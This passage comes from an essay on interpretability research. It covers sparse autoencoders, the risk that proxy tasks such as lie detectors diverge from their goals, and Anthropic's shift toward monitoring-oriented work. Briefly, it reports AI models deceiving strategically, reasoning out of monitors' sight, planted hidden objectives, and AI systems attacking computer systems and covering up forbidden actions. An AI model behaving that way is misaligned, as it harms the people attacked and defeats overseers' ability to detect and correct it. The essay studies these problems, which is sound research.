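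Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovery. Nanda and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. They also helped auditors uncover the planted objective described earlier. A researcher who knows what she wants to detect can collect examples with and without it and train a probe. If she doesn't know, she can't collect those examples, but a sparse autoencoder may suggest something to look for because it sorts the model's activity without labeled examples. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but didn't dismiss them.

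Work on them has continued. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant and still called them a valuable tool. The May edition reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Choosing features more carefully might therefore improve on some of the earlier results.

A more basic challenge concerns the reason for building sparse autoencoders, which researchers thought they needed because networks seemed to pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. After many months of studying neurons, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to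 the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle something that was much less tangled than they believed. Sparse autoencoders had often done poorly on practical tasks, but those results could not show that the theory behind the method was mistaken. Finding that out required patient study of neurons, which is a point in favour of research driven by curiosity. Researchers still have to test whether working with neurons directly gives better results on the tasks where sparse autoencoders did badly.

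### Can a proxy task be misleading?

Nanda and colleagues themselves point out that once researchers optimize for a measure, it may stop tracking what they care about. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such remarks but fail on a model that deceived people strategically. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task might diverge from its goal, and to change the task when it does.

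That is sensible, but it gives no way to notice the moment. The goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can check the task against it. One partial safeguard is to develop a method on some kinds of deception and keep other kinds aside for a single test at the end. A method that only fits the quirks of the first set should do much worse on that test. This wouldn't help with a kind of deception that nobody thought to include.

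A different objection is that people can change a model's behaviour without understanding it, for example by asking a chatbot to be more polite. If researchers keep only the methods that beat such simple alternatives, they may discard good explanations that give no practical advantage. They may also mistake a useful tool for an explanation. Natural language autoencoders helped an auditor find a planted objective, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of a model's activity led to a given description.

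The best reply is that some tests are harder to pass without understanding than others. Orgad and colleagues imagine a researcher who thinks she has found the part of a language model that compares two items when the model sorts a list. If she is right, she should be able to adjust that part to make two items of her choosing swap places without changing the rest of the list or the model's other abilities.

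This is better evidence than a general improvement because it has a higher likelihood ratio, the measure used in the detection-theory argument. Suppose that adjusting a component makes a model more polite 90% of the time if the researcher's explanation is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Success then multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.5. If swapping the two chosen items would work 80% of the time with a correct explanation and 2% of the time with a wrong one, success multiplies those odds by 40. If she starts from even odds, her confidence should rise to 60% in the first case and about 98% in the second.

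Nanda and colleagues write that when a project aims at understanding, its proxy task can simply be a prediction that could turn out to be false. This test doesn't require a practical benefit, so it should be acceptable to people who value understanding for itself. Anyone who claims a practical benefit still needs to make the practical comparison. An explanation may predict a model's behaviour very well and still be less useful for changing it than a one-line instruction, and researchers should report both results.

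### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason to study a model's internal activity is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have recently attacked real people's computer systems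 and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its internal activity may contain evidence that its answers don't.

The team's experience also played a part. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. That caution makes sense because natural language autoencoders often produce made-up details.

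The announcement shows what one well-informed team considers urgent. It is weaker evidence that complete understanding is impossible or would be useless, and the team is continuing basic research on how models think and generalize. Unlike most university researchers, Anthropic has models to monitor and incidents to explain. A researcher who can't access the internal activity of the leading models could share all of Lindsey's concerns and still reasonably choose a longer project.

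### Value and effort

This debate often mixes up two disagreements, one of which is about what is valuable. Some people think understanding a model is worthwhile even if nobody ever uses the knowledge, just as others value understanding distant galaxies. Experiments can't refute this view, but they can show whether a claimed understanding of a model is correct.

The other disagreement is about how to divide people, money and time, and it can arise even among people who want the same thing. Suppose they all care only about safety. A focused project has a 50% chance of producing a benefit of 1, so its expected benefit is 0.5. An exploratory project has a 1% chance of producing a benefit of 100, so its expected benefit is 1, and they should prefer it. If they then learn that only a quarter of such discoveries would mature before dangerous systems arrive, the exploratory project's expected benefit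 falls to 0.25, and they should prefer the focused project even though their values haven't changed.

Most of the dispute between Bau and Nanda seems to be of this second kind. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They argue that the field already does more of it than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher should usually choose something more practical. Bau could share all their values and still think that they underestimate the rare large discoveries.

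The choice is also less stark in practice. Nanda and colleagues say Lindsey's team follows its curiosity about a behaviour until it understands it, then uses objective tasks mainly to check the result. They consider the team unusually successful, but attribute this partly to its good judgment about what to study and doubt that most researchers could do the same.

Better records would help settle how to divide the effort. Someone could list all the interpretability projects that began in a given year, including those that led nowhere, then count how many produced something that people outside the field used and record how long that took. Induction heads and the chess concepts would both appear on such a list, but the decision depends on how many other projects would appear with them.
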